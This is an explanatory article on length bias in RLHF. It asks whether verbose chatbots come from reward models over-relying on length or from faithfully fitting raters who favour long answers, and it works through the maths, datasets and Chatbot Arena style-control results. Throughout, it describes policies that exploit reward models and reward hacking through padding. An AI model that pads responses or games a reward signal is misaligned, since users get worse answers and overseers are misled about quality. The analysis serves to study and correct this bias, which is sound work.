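# Verbosity bias in AI models: a failure to attach to the value concept, or a faithful fit to flawed preference labels?

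## What do the two explanations of verbose AI models claim?

Verbosity bias, or length bias, is a preference for longer responses beyond what their quality warrants. The term can apply to the people who compare responses, the network that learns to score them, or the language model that writes them. Chatbots trained on human preferences tend to write long answers, with headings and bullet points, where a sentence or two would do. One of the two main explanations is that the scoring network came to rely on length instead of what makes an answer good. The other is that the people who compare responses reward length, and the network learned their judgments correctly.

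*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of padding. The concise response to "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" is "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The padded version makes the same three points in 41 words instead of 10. It opens with a long clause about jogging or cycling for at least half an hour a day, then turns better heart health into "enhanced cardiovascular system functionality" and stronger muscles into "muscular fortification through resistance training". The two responses are a counterfactual pair, meaning two versions of one response that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature, which here is length.

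A concise response is better than a padded one for most purposes, but a scoring network may give the padded one a higher score. The network learned to score responses from comparisons between them, so its bias towards padding comes from those comparisons, from how it learned from them, or from both.

### From preference labels to a policy

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising a policy.

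In the first step, a language model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The rater may be a paid annotator, a user who votes, or another AI model. The record of this choice, called a preference label, includes only which response the rater picked, not why or how much better it was.

The second step produces the reward model, a network that gives any response a score. Developers usually build it from a language model that has already learned to predict text. The blog post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes the change: the last layer, which normally outputs a probability for each of some 50,000 vocabulary items, gives way to a layer that outputs one number. To connect that number to the labels, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that one item beats another in a comparison:

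$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(s_1 - s_2) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The reward model $r$ gives the responses the scores $s_1 = r(x,y_1)$ and $s_2 = r(x,y_2)$. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give one half, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73, whether the scores are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100.

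Training then minimises the following loss, where $y_w$ is the response that the rater chose and $y_l$ the one that the rater rejected:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss is large when the reward model gives a low probability to the rater's choice. Minimising it raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's, with the strongest push on pairs that the model currently gets wrong. Where raters disagree, the loss is lowest when the gap between the scores reproduces their split. If three raters in four choose response A over response B, the best gap is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 points in A's favour, which gives A a probability of 0.75. The loss measures agreement with the raters and has no separate term for quality.

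In the third step the reward model trains the policy, which is the language model that writes the responses. Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its size. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is least reliable on text unlike its training data.

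Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the policy on the labels without a separate reward model. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) explain in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* that these methods still have an implicit reward model. A response's implicit reward is higher the more training has raised its probability relative to the starting model. So the same question about length applies to these methods.

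### Pointing an objective at a concept

The dispute bears on a larger question in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want. A network that predicts human text well must represent many human concepts, and the question is whether later training could make one of them the system's objective.

John Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default* distinguishes having a concept from pointing to it. A molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest contains all the information about its trees, but a user would still have to work out which molecules make up a tree. Neural networks trained for prediction often make the concept easier to locate. In some of them, a single neuron or one direction in the network's internal activity responds to trees. If human values have an equally simple representation, training could connect an objective to it. Wentworth put the chance of a simple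 representation at perhaps 70 percent, and the chance that training would then end up using it at 10 to 20 percent.

The second figure is low because any process for recording what people want gives only a proxy for it. A network can score well on the records by using its concept of human values, but it may score better by modelling how the records were made, including the mistakes. Wentworth's hopeful case requires labels that are accurate enough to single out human values but too noisy for the network to learn the details of the recording process. He accepts that there may be no level of label quality that meets both conditions.

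Here, concept attachment means training that makes a network's score or goal depend on a particular concept it already represents. Reward models offer a small, observable case. Developers want the score to depend on the value concept, which is whether a response is good for the person who asked. The score could instead depend on the rater-approval concept, which is what raters would choose, including their errors. Or it could depend heavily on length, which is easy to detect in the text. In a dataset where the better answers are mostly the longer ones, all three would predict most of the labels. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* suggests, as an unsubstantiated hypothesis, that reward models mostly reuse concepts from the original language model.

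Some people see length bias as a warning about concept attachment in general. They reason that the pretrained network already had some concept of a helpful answer, yet preference training still gave weight to length. On this view, gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps that lower the loss, would favor a simple concept over a rich one whenever the simple one works nearly as well. The same could happen with human values.

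This is a claim about inductive bias, a learner's tendency to learn some functions rather than others that fit the same data equally well. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) makes a general version of this claim for reasoning tasks. It proposes that, among solutions of comparable training value, gradient-based optimisation may favour features that are easier to learn. The paper measures ease by the number of examples a network needs to learn a feature to a given accuracy, starting from random weights. It assumes, rather than shows, that shortcuts need far fewer examples. This assumption applies less directly to reward models, because they do not start from random weights. If pretraining has already produced a concept of a good answer, a reward model may also need few examples to learn to use that concept.

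### A shortcut in the network, or a preference in the raters

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, blame the reward model, which they write "often finds shortcuts to bypass its intended objectives" and wrongly treats longer responses as the ones humans prefer. They argue that the human intent behind the labels depends on the content of the prompt and the response. Length is a nuisance feature that happens to correlate with that content, so relying on it lowers the loss. Ordinary testing may miss the problem because a test set from the same source contains the same correlation. Their proposed remedy also treats length as an easy pattern to learn. They train a second, smaller network with a higher learning rate, expect it to absorb the length signal, and discard it before training the policy.

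*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a recent survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), takes this reasoning further. A reward model must compress many qualities of a response into one number, and some features survive the compression better than others. The survey argues that length is one of these "survivor features" and receives disproportionate weight because a single score can represent it more easily than conciseness. Once the score no longer separates good responses from merely long ones, the survey says, training "will always favor the easier option".

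If that is right, better raters would only partly help. Thorough answers are often longer than careless ones, so even careful raters would produce labels that correlate with length. The reward model would still over-rely on length, giving it more weight than the raters did when comparing answers of equal quality.

*ODIN* (2024), a paper from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland about removing the length signal from reward scores, attributes verbosity after RLHF largely to "a preference among human raters for longer responses". Raters might have this preference because checking a long technical answer takes time, and many earn a fixed amount per example, which encourages them to hurry. Wang and colleagues emphasize compression, but they also suggest that raters find complex answers hard to evaluate and treat length as a sign of thoroughness.

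The mathematics of the loss supports this explanation. Suppose raters usually choose the longer of two equally good responses. A reward model that ignored length would mispredict those choices and have a higher loss than one that used length, so training would favour using length even if it were a difficult feature to learn. A reward model is a faithful fit if it gives length the same weight as its raters did, at fixed quality. Its high score for the padded exercise answer would then be evidence about the labels, but very little evidence about inductive bias. Inductive bias concerns the choice between functions that fit equally well, and the function that ignores length fits worse.

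The published statements mix the two explanations. Shen and colleagues accept that annotators may favour longer text, and *ODIN* adds that a reward model can easily exploit this preference. A reward model could therefore inherit a length bias from its raters and then exaggerate it. Much of the dispute is about degree, and settling it requires measuring how much weight the raters and the reward model each give to length.

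The word "shortcut" also fits both explanations. *DynaCF* (2026) defines shortcut learning as reliance on correlations that are predictive in the training data but misaligned with the intended task. On that definition, a faithful fit to raters who like length is also a shortcut, because the developers intended quality. Ye and colleagues describe a more specific symptom, a sharp drop in accuracy on new data where length no longer correlates with the chosen response. Raters who reward length for its own sake would not produce such data, even on new prompts.

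### Errors in the feedback and errors in generalising from it

Casper and colleagues distinguish problems with human feedback from problems with the reward model that can arise even when the feedback is good.

A hypothetical case illustrates flawed feedback. Evaluators always recognise that actions of type A are worth 1. Actions of type B are worth 10, but evaluators recognise this in only 40 percent of examples and count the value as zero in the rest. Comparisons will then favour A in 60 percent of cases, although B is worth more on average. A reward model that fits these comparisons perfectly will rank A above B, because the error is in the comparisons.

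Misgeneralisation is a different failure, and it can happen even when every label is correct. Casper and colleagues point out that many functions can fit the same feedback, even with unlimited data, and that a reward model can learn one that tracks an incidental feature of the examples. The error then shows up on responses unlike those in the training data, and a policy begins to produce such responses during training.

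In the exercise example, a rater who picks the padded response because it sounds expert has made a feedback error, and a reward model that scores that response higher has predicted the rater's choice correctly. If raters consistently pick the concise response and the reward model still scores the padded one higher, the reward model has misgeneralised. Clearer instructions and more time for raters address feedback errors, while misgeneralisation calls for a change in how the network learns or for examples that remove the correlation between length and quality.

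Casper and colleagues also observe that reward models learn to reflect human approval instead of human benefit. The division between the two explanations leaves open whether a faithful fit to approval is itself a failure to learn the value concept.

### Better long answers, and length from policy training

Longer answers may be better. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *A Long Way to Go* that optimising for length may be legitimate, because longer answers can be more informative. Even the padded exercise answer mentions half an hour a day and names two suitable activities, which might be useful to someone about to take up exercise. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) separates a response's desirability, which includes its relevance and logic, from its "information mass", the amount of information it carries. To the extent that a rater or reward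 model prefers a longer response because it contains more information the person can use, that preference is not a length bias.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) argues that a reward model should ignore length only when correctness stays the same. The paper uses mathematics questions, where a writer can lengthen or shorten an answer without making it wrong. With open-ended advice, it is harder to check that a change in length leaves correctness the same.

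Policy training itself may also add length. Singhal and colleagues note that earlier researchers had seen responses grow longer after RLHF and had largely dismissed the growth as an artefact of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for the third step. A policy can be far more verbose than its raters' preferences suggest because it maximises the score rather than reproducing the raters' split. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good responses 55 percent of the time, and the reward model fits this exactly. The score gap is $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. Under the policy objective above, the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of writing the longer response by $e^{0.2/\beta}$, which is more than fifty when $\beta$ is 0.05. Real training runs usually stop short of the ideal policy, but even a slight preference, faithfully learned, can greatly affect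 what the policy writes. A verbose policy is therefore weak evidence that its reward model over-relied on length.

Policies can grow verbose even when there are no preference labels for a reward model to fit. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points to training against written rubrics, in which most criteria reward the presence of some content. A longer response has more room to include that content.

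## How could one tell a faithful fit from an unfaithful one?

Policy training can magnify a slight preference for length, so a chatbot's long answers do not show how heavily its reward model weights length or whether that weight came from the raters. To find out, researchers have to separate the effect of length from the effect of quality.

### Three weights on length

A simple model treats a response's score as a weighted sum:

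$$\text{score} = a \times \text{quality} + b \times \text{length}$$

Quality covers accuracy, relevance and useful information, so $b$ reflects only what length adds when those are equal. The same formula can describe how good a response is for the person who asked, how raters choose, and how the reward model scores. Each has its own weight on length:

- $b_{\text{value}}$ is the weight that the value concept warrants. It is zero if extra words do the reader neither good nor harm, and negative if they waste the reader's time.
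- $b_{\text{rater}}$ is the weight that length has in the raters' choices.
- $b_{\text{model}}$ is the weight that length has in the reward model's scores.

The reward model's length bias is then the sum of two gaps:

$$b_{\text{model}} - b_{\text{value}} = \underbrace{(b_{\text{rater}} - b_{\text{value}})}_{\text{label error}} + \underbrace{(b_{\text{model}} - b_{\text{rater}})}_{\text{misfit}}$$

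A fit is faithful when its misfit is zero, however large the label error. Over-reliance on length is positive misfit, and it can occur even when the raters have no length bias.

The Bradley-Terry formula puts the raters' weight and the reward model's weight in the same unit, log-odds. The difference between two responses' scores is the log-odds of choosing the first over the second, which is the natural logarithm of the first's probability of being chosen divided by the second's.

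Suppose raters compare many pairs of responses, one short and one long, that are equally good for the person who asked. Under the value concept, the difference in length, counted as one unit, has a weight of zero. If the raters choose the longer response 55.7 percent of the time, the odds are 0.557 to 0.443, or about 1.26. The raters' weight on length is the natural logarithm of those odds, 0.229, and all of it is label error.

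Three reward models trained on these raters' labels have different length weights. The first has a weight of 0 and predicts an even split, so it does not fit the raters, though its developers might be glad that it ignores length. The second has a weight of 0.229 and predicts 55.7 percent, which is a faithful fit. The third has a weight of 0.9 and predicts 71 percent. Its misfit is 0.671, about three times the label error that it also inherits.

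A full comparison needs the weights on both length and quality, for the raters and for the reward model, because the length weight alone depends on the scale of the scores. If a reward model doubles every score gap, its weight on length doubles, but so does its weight on quality. The model is then overconfident in general, but the ratio $b/a$, which gives the amount of quality that one unit of length can outweigh, stays the same.

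A single weight on length is also a simplification. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that the ideal conciseness depends on the task, and that a summary should be more concise than creative writing. A reward model could match its raters on average while giving length too much weight in summaries and too little in stories.

### When training recovers the raters' weight

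Under ideal conditions, standard reward model training produces a faithful fit. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) prove this in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* for raters whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with each response's appeal to the rater, $p^*(y)$, in place of $e^{r(y)}$. If every possible pair has some chance of appearing in the data, the training loss is lowest when $e^{r(y)}$ is proportional to $p^*(y)$. In the worked example, the long response has about 1.26 times the appeal of the short one, so the best score gap is the log of that ratio, or 0.229 when the ratio isn't rounded first. Dumoulin and colleagues also simulated a rater comparing points on a line. From 32,768 comparisons, a small four-layer network recovered the two-peaked preference pattern that had generated the labels.

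The proof holds whether or not the rater's preferences are good. *Reward Bias Substitution* gives a constructed example in which the true reward depends on one feature, but the annotators also reward two irrelevant features. With enough comparisons, a reward model of the right form recovers all the annotators' weights, including those on the irrelevant features, so its error comes entirely from the labels.

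Real training doesn't meet these conditions because the data are finite, the network may be unable to represent the raters' preferences, and raters may not follow the assumed rule. Dumoulin and colleagues show that wrong assumptions about how raters choose can produce badly tuned policies, and warn that a population with diverse viewpoints may be hard to learn from. A poor fit can therefore have causes unrelated to a tendency to learn easy features.

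### Why counting wins misleads

Researchers need counterfactual pairs to measure the weights directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues make them by having a language model lengthen a response, then rewrite the long version back into a short one. They compare the two rewritten versions, so that any side effects of rewriting are present in both.

They then measure the reward model's "skew", the share of pairs in which it gives the altered response, here the longer one, a higher score. They also measure its "miscalibration", the share in which the response it scores higher differs from the majority choice of three people. They write that a reward model's skew should ideally be close to the rate at which people prefer the altered response.

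The worked example shows the problem with this standard. The faithful reward model gives the longer response a lead of 0.229 points in every pair, so its skew is 100 percent. Single raters choose the longer response only 55.7 percent of the time. For majorities of three, the share is

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.585 \quad \text{when } p = 0.557$$

Comparing the reward model's 100 percent with the raters' 58.5 percent would wrongly suggest that the model over-relied on length. The model with a weight of 0.9 also scores the longer response higher in every pair, so the count cannot distinguish it from the faithful model. A model with no weight on length would favour the longer response in about half the pairs, because of small unrelated differences. That share would be the closest to the raters' figure, even though the model does not fit the raters.

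Miscalibration has a related problem. The faithful model disagrees with the majority whenever at least two of the three raters pick the shorter response, which happens 41.5 percent of the time. No reward model could do better on these pairs, because nothing in the responses shows which panels will prefer the shorter one. The human figure also depends on the size of the panel, even when each rater's preferences stay the same. A majority of 101 independent raters, each with the same slight preference for the longer response, would favour it in about 88 percent of pairs.

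In real tests, rewriting may also change quality slightly, which makes the gap smaller. Suppose these changes shift the score difference by random amounts that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a point. The faithful model then favours the longer response in about 68 percent of pairs, against about 55 percent for single raters. Someone comparing the raw counts would still wrongly conclude that the model over-relies on length.

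A better test is to convert each score gap into a probability with the function $\sigma$, average the probabilities, and compare the average with individual raters' choices. The averages for the three reward models are 50, 55.7 and 71 percent, and only the faithful model's average matches the raters' choices. The test requires scores on the log-odds scale, so a developer must first undo any rescaling.

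Telling a faithful fit from an unfaithful one also requires enough votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three votes on each of 100 pairs for each feature they studied. If the 300 votes on a feature were independent, an observed share of 55.7 percent would have a 95 percent margin of error of about 5.6 points. That would rule out a true share of 71 percent, but only barely rule out an even split.

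### How a faithful reward model produces a verbose policy

A policy's length is even less informative than a count of wins. For a prompt $x$, the policy that maximises the training objective, with its penalty of size $\beta$, is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective, which becomes

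$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

Only the last term depends on the policy $\pi$. The divergence in it is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Training against the reward model multiplies the odds of writing the longer of two equally good responses by $e^{b_{\text{model}}/\beta}$. With the faithful weight of 0.229 and $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is $e^{2.29}$, or about 9.9, so a policy that wrote the longer response half the time now writes it about 91 percent of the time. With the over-reliant model's weight of 0.9, it would do so more than 99.9 percent of the time. Both policies would look verbose to a user, although only the second has an unfaithful reward model.

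Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe the extreme case of a policy that only maximises reward. If 51 percent of people prefer one response, that policy will produce it every time, even with a perfect reward model. The KL penalty weakens this effect, but the policy matches the raters' split only when the penalty's weight, $\beta$, is 1 and the starting model is equally likely to write either response.

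The result therefore also depends on how often the starting model writes the long answer. With the faithful reward model and $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that starts at 1 percent ends at about 9 percent, and one that starts at 90 percent ends at about 99 percent.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the standard penalty with one that makes the policy reproduce the reward model's preferences instead of exaggerating them. In their tests on Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight language model, the new penalty brought the policy's preferences closer to the reward model's, but it did not make responses shorter. At one setting, the average length was 131 with the standard penalty and between 207 and 256 with the new one. A likely reason is that the new penalty favours less probable responses, and each added word makes a response less probable.

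Policy training can also lengthen responses when the reward model gives length no weight. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies agreement with users' mistaken beliefs, but its result covers any behaviour. The ideal policy shows a behaviour more often than the starting model does exactly when the starting model's responses with that behaviour have a higher average $e^{r/\beta}$ than those without it. Long responses could meet this condition because the reward model rewards length, or because the longer responses are better.

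Shapira and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for best-of-$N$ sampling, where a system generates $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose the candidates are equally good and each is long with probability one half. With four candidates, the system returns a short response only if all four are short, so it returns a long one 94 percent of the time. This percentage is the same whether the length weight is 0.9, 0.229 or 0.001.

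### Length as a stand-in for quality

A reward model can over-rely on length even if the raters have no length bias and training finds the best available fit. This happens when the model cannot detect quality but length correlates with it.

Suppose raters ignore length and choose the better of two responses 85 percent of the time. In the training data, the better response is also the longer one in 80 percent of pairs. Raters then choose the longer response with probability

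$$0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.71$$

A reward model that can detect only length minimizes its loss by reproducing this split, which requires a length weight of about 0.9. That makes it identical to the over-reliant model in the worked example. Given two equally good responses, it predicts that raters will choose the longer one 71 percent of the time, while they would actually split evenly. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. When an analysis leaves out a cause, it attributes that cause's effect to a correlated variable. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that reward models will have this bias if they miss any feature that influences the raters' choices.

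Detecting quality imperfectly lowers the best length weight less than one might expect. Suppose the reward model has an internal signal of which response is better, and the signal's errors are unrelated to length. If the signal is right 80 percent of the time, the best length weight falls only from 0.90 to 0.72. At 95 percent accuracy the weight is still 0.34, and it reaches zero only when the signal is always right.

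The raters give length no weight, so any weight the model gives it is over-reliance by definition. But this is only weak evidence that gradient descent favours easy features, because a model that cannot fully detect quality predicts more accurately when it uses length. The remedy also differs from the one for biased raters. More careful labelling of the same pairs would not remove the weight on length, and could increase it by making the better response win more often. A reward model that detects quality better would reduce the weight, as would new training pairs in which the longer response is better only half the time.

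### What preference labels cannot settle

The calculations above assume that someone can tell quality and length apart, but a set of labels may not contain enough information to do so.

Preference labels depend only on the differences between responses' scores, so we can't tell from them whether every response to a prompt should score five points higher. This ambiguity is harmless because the ideal policy would be the same either way.

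A more serious ambiguity arises when two features always move together. If one extra unit of quality comes with one extra unit of length in every training pair, the score gap depends only on the sum of their weights, $a + b$. Weights of 1 on quality and 0 on length then fit as well as 0.1 and 0.9, and more labels of the same kind cannot distinguish them. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes this as a spurious feature becoming indistinguishable from a relevant one. Inductive bias matters most here because the data favor neither set of weights.

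Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out three conditions that together are enough for labels to reveal what causes raters to prefer a response:

- The label records the choice that the rater would make between the responses shown.
- No hidden factor influences both which responses a rater sees and which ones the rater prefers. Medical experts break this condition if they ask specialised questions, receive detailed answers and also like detail more than other users do.
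- Every combination of relevant features can occur. Responses that are both complete and succinct are rare, which makes it hard to separate a liking for completeness from a liking for length.

An experiment in the same paper shows what happens when features are strongly but not perfectly correlated. The researchers took responses with separate ratings for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated labels from a fixed rule that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three quarters. They varied the correlation between the two ratings in the training data and tested the reward models on new examples. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on examples with the same correlation fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 percent. On examples where the correlation was negative, it fell from 64.5 to 57.8 percent.

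The labels followed a known rule, so biased raters cannot explain the loss, most of which ordinary testing would have missed. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the loss to limited data, because unlimited examples would eventually separate two features whose correlation is below 1.

Label error is harder to find than misfit because $b_{\text{value}}$ appears nowhere in the labels. Suppose raters favour longer responses by 0.229 at equal accuracy and coverage. The data would look the same whether the extra words helped readers by that amount or not at all. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes length as a mixed case, because it can contribute directly by making an answer more comprehensive but also tracks hedging and flattery. Separating these parts takes evidence from outside the labels, such as experiments that change one feature at a time or judgments from a source that researchers already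 trust.

Comparing raters helps only if their biases differ. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, labels from several people can isolate the features that matter. One condition is that no irrelevant feature influences every rater. If all the raters prefer longer responses, the method cannot identify length as a bias. Similarly, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, which quality-control checks for agreement will not remove.

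Majority voting can strengthen a bias that raters share. In the worked example, majorities of three choose the longer response 58.5 percent of the time. A reward model trained on those majority votes would learn a length weight of 0.344, compared with 0.229 from single raters' labels. Its weight on quality would grow by a similar proportion, so the balance between the two would hardly change. A researcher who compared this reward model with single raters would still find an apparent misfit, caused by the voting rule.

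Suppose developers remove the length term from a reward model and test the result on a fixed set of responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score computed on that set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias to another feature or one that makes responses worse. This holds even if the testers know the true reward.

The effect on the policy depends on correlations in the starting model's responses, which may differ from those in the fixed set. In a simple version with features measured in standard deviations, removing a length weight $b$ changes the average of a second feature by $-\rho b/\beta$, where $\rho$ is that feature's correlation with length in the starting model's responses. With $b = 0.229$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the second feature falls by about 1.1 standard deviations. Testers can detect such a shift by comparing responses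 from policies trained with and without the correction.

### Predictions for each kind of measurement

Either a bias toward easy features or an inability to detect quality would cause over-reliance, so the table lists the two causes separately. The first three rows cover pairs of equally good responses.

| Measurement | Faithful fit to biased raters | Over-reliance on an easy feature | Over-reliance from undetected quality |
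|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' choices | Favour the longer response | May split evenly | May split evenly |
| Reward model's predicted probability for the longer response | Matches the raters' share | Exceeds the raters' share | Exceeds the raters' share |
| How often the longer response scores higher | Nearly always | Nearly always | Nearly always |
| Length weight after unbiased raters relabel the same training pairs | Falls to zero | Stays positive | Stays positive |
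| Length weight after training on pairs where length and quality are unrelated | Stays at the raters' weight | Falls towards the raters' weight | Falls to the raters' weight |
| Length weight in a reward model that detects quality better | Stays at the raters' weight | May stay too high | Falls towards the raters' weight |
| Policy's responses after training | Longer | Longer | Longer |

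## Do human raters themselves reward length and formatting?

Whether a reward model over-relies on length depends on how much its raters rewarded length in the first place. The simplest measure is how often the longer of two responses wins. Singhal and colleagues calculated the accuracy of a rule that always picks the longer response and ignores what either one says. If length and preference were unrelated, the rule would be right half the time. It did better on all three datasets they studied:

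- WebGPT: 55.7 percent. Human annotators compared long answers to general questions, in about 19,600 pairs.
- Stack: 59.6 percent. The pairs are answers to technical questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The preferred answer is the one with more upvotes from users.
- RLCD: 63.1 percent. No rater compared these responses. A language model wrote both, one of them under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and the dataset counts the other as preferred.

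Only WebGPT has the usual kind of human preference label, and its labels favour length the least. RLCD's labels favour length the most, though nobody expressed a preference in that dataset. The model that wrote RLCD's responses apparently writes more when its instructions ask for a helpful answer, so a dataset can favour long responses even if no rater is biased towards length.

The 55.7 percent for WebGPT also appears in the worked example, where it gave a length weight of 0.229 on the assumption that both responses were equally good. WebGPT's annotators compared answers that differed in quality, so the weight they put on length between equally good answers could be higher or lower than 0.229.

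### Length and formatting in larger datasets

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared the preferred and rejected responses in four sets of preference labels. One set comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers to their prompt. In nearly 50,000 of these votes, the preferred answer averaged 191.64 words and the rejected one 159.77. Exclamation marks appeared in 18.52 percent of preferred answers and 15.77 percent of rejected ones. Users also favoured answers with bold text, lists and an affirmative tone.

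The gap is much smaller in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports that preferred texts averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. The difference is about three words, and most pairs were close in length.

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred | Rejected | Preferred text is longer by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
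| Chatbot Arena | Users | 191.64 words | 159.77 words | 20% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 956 characters | 940 characters | 1.7% |
| RLHFlow-Preference | A mixture | 167.30 words | 140.01 words | 19% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198.34 words | 175.48 words | 13% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325.43 words | 239.36 words | 36% |

The percentage for HH-RLHF may be too low. Each record contains two versions of a whole conversation, which usually differ only in the last reply. If the character counts include the shared text, the replies themselves differ by more than 1.7 percent. The dataset also mixes judgments about helpfulness with judgments about safety, and a short refusal may be the better reply to a dangerous request. A preference for brevity in the safety comparisons could therefore cancel a preference for length in the helpfulness comparisons.

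Other evidence suggests that length did matter to these raters. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) plotted the human choices in HH-RLHF against the difference in word count and found that people tended to choose the longer text. When Oprea and Bâra gave a reward model the length of each response as a separate input, its accuracy in predicting the choices rose from 72 to 75 percent. A toxicity score helped more, raising accuracy to 78 percent.

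Differences like these have at least three possible causes:

- Longer answers may contain more that is useful.
- Raters may treat length as a quick sign of effort or expertise.
- Better writers may happen to write more. A strong model's answers could win because they are correct, and also be long for unrelated reasons.

Formatting rates are also confounded by length. A longer answer has more room for an exclamation mark or a list, so these features would be more common in preferred answers even if raters ignored them.

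### Style control in Chatbot Arena

The third cause is the easiest to test in Chatbot Arena, because the same models meet many times. The regression in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a blog post from the group that ran the site, gives every model its own strength and adds four features of style:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\big)$$

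$\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models. Each $z$ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, either length or the number of lists, headers or bold passages. Each $\gamma$ is the weight of that feature in users' votes. If one model wins because it is generally better, its strength accounts for that. The length weight is therefore estimated from votes where the difference in length is larger or smaller than the two models' strengths would explain.

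For each feature, the regression uses the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then normalised the features so that their weights are comparable.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
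| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest weight. Assuming the features are normalised by standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong model's answer wins about 56 percent of votes. An answer with one standard deviation more lists wins less than 51 percent. The weight on lists falls by nearly three quarters once the regression controls for length, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers. Adding formatting to the regression hardly changes the weight on length.

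Even these modest weights affected the rankings. With all four features controlled for, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A model's style is much the same in every vote, so a small advantage per vote accumulates.

The regression gives each model a single strength score, so it does not control for the quality of individual answers. A model may write its longest answers to the questions it handles best. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The weight of 0.249 therefore excludes much of the effect of better models writing more, but it still reflects both a preference for useful content and a preference for length itself.

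The site, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, still uses style control, according to its *FAQ*. It appears to be the default for ordinary chat. In August 2025, LMArena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that the search leaderboard would default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, because style has different effects there. Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* Scale AI's rival leaderboard controls for length, formatting and loading time, according to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

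These corrections change the rankings but not the votes, so a developer who trains a reward model on the raw votes will still have labels that favour length.

### More words or more information

Raters could be responding to the extra words in a long answer or to the extra information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits quality into desirability and information mass. It measures information mass by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is to someone who already knows the question. Repeating a one-paragraph answer two more times triples its length but adds almost no information.

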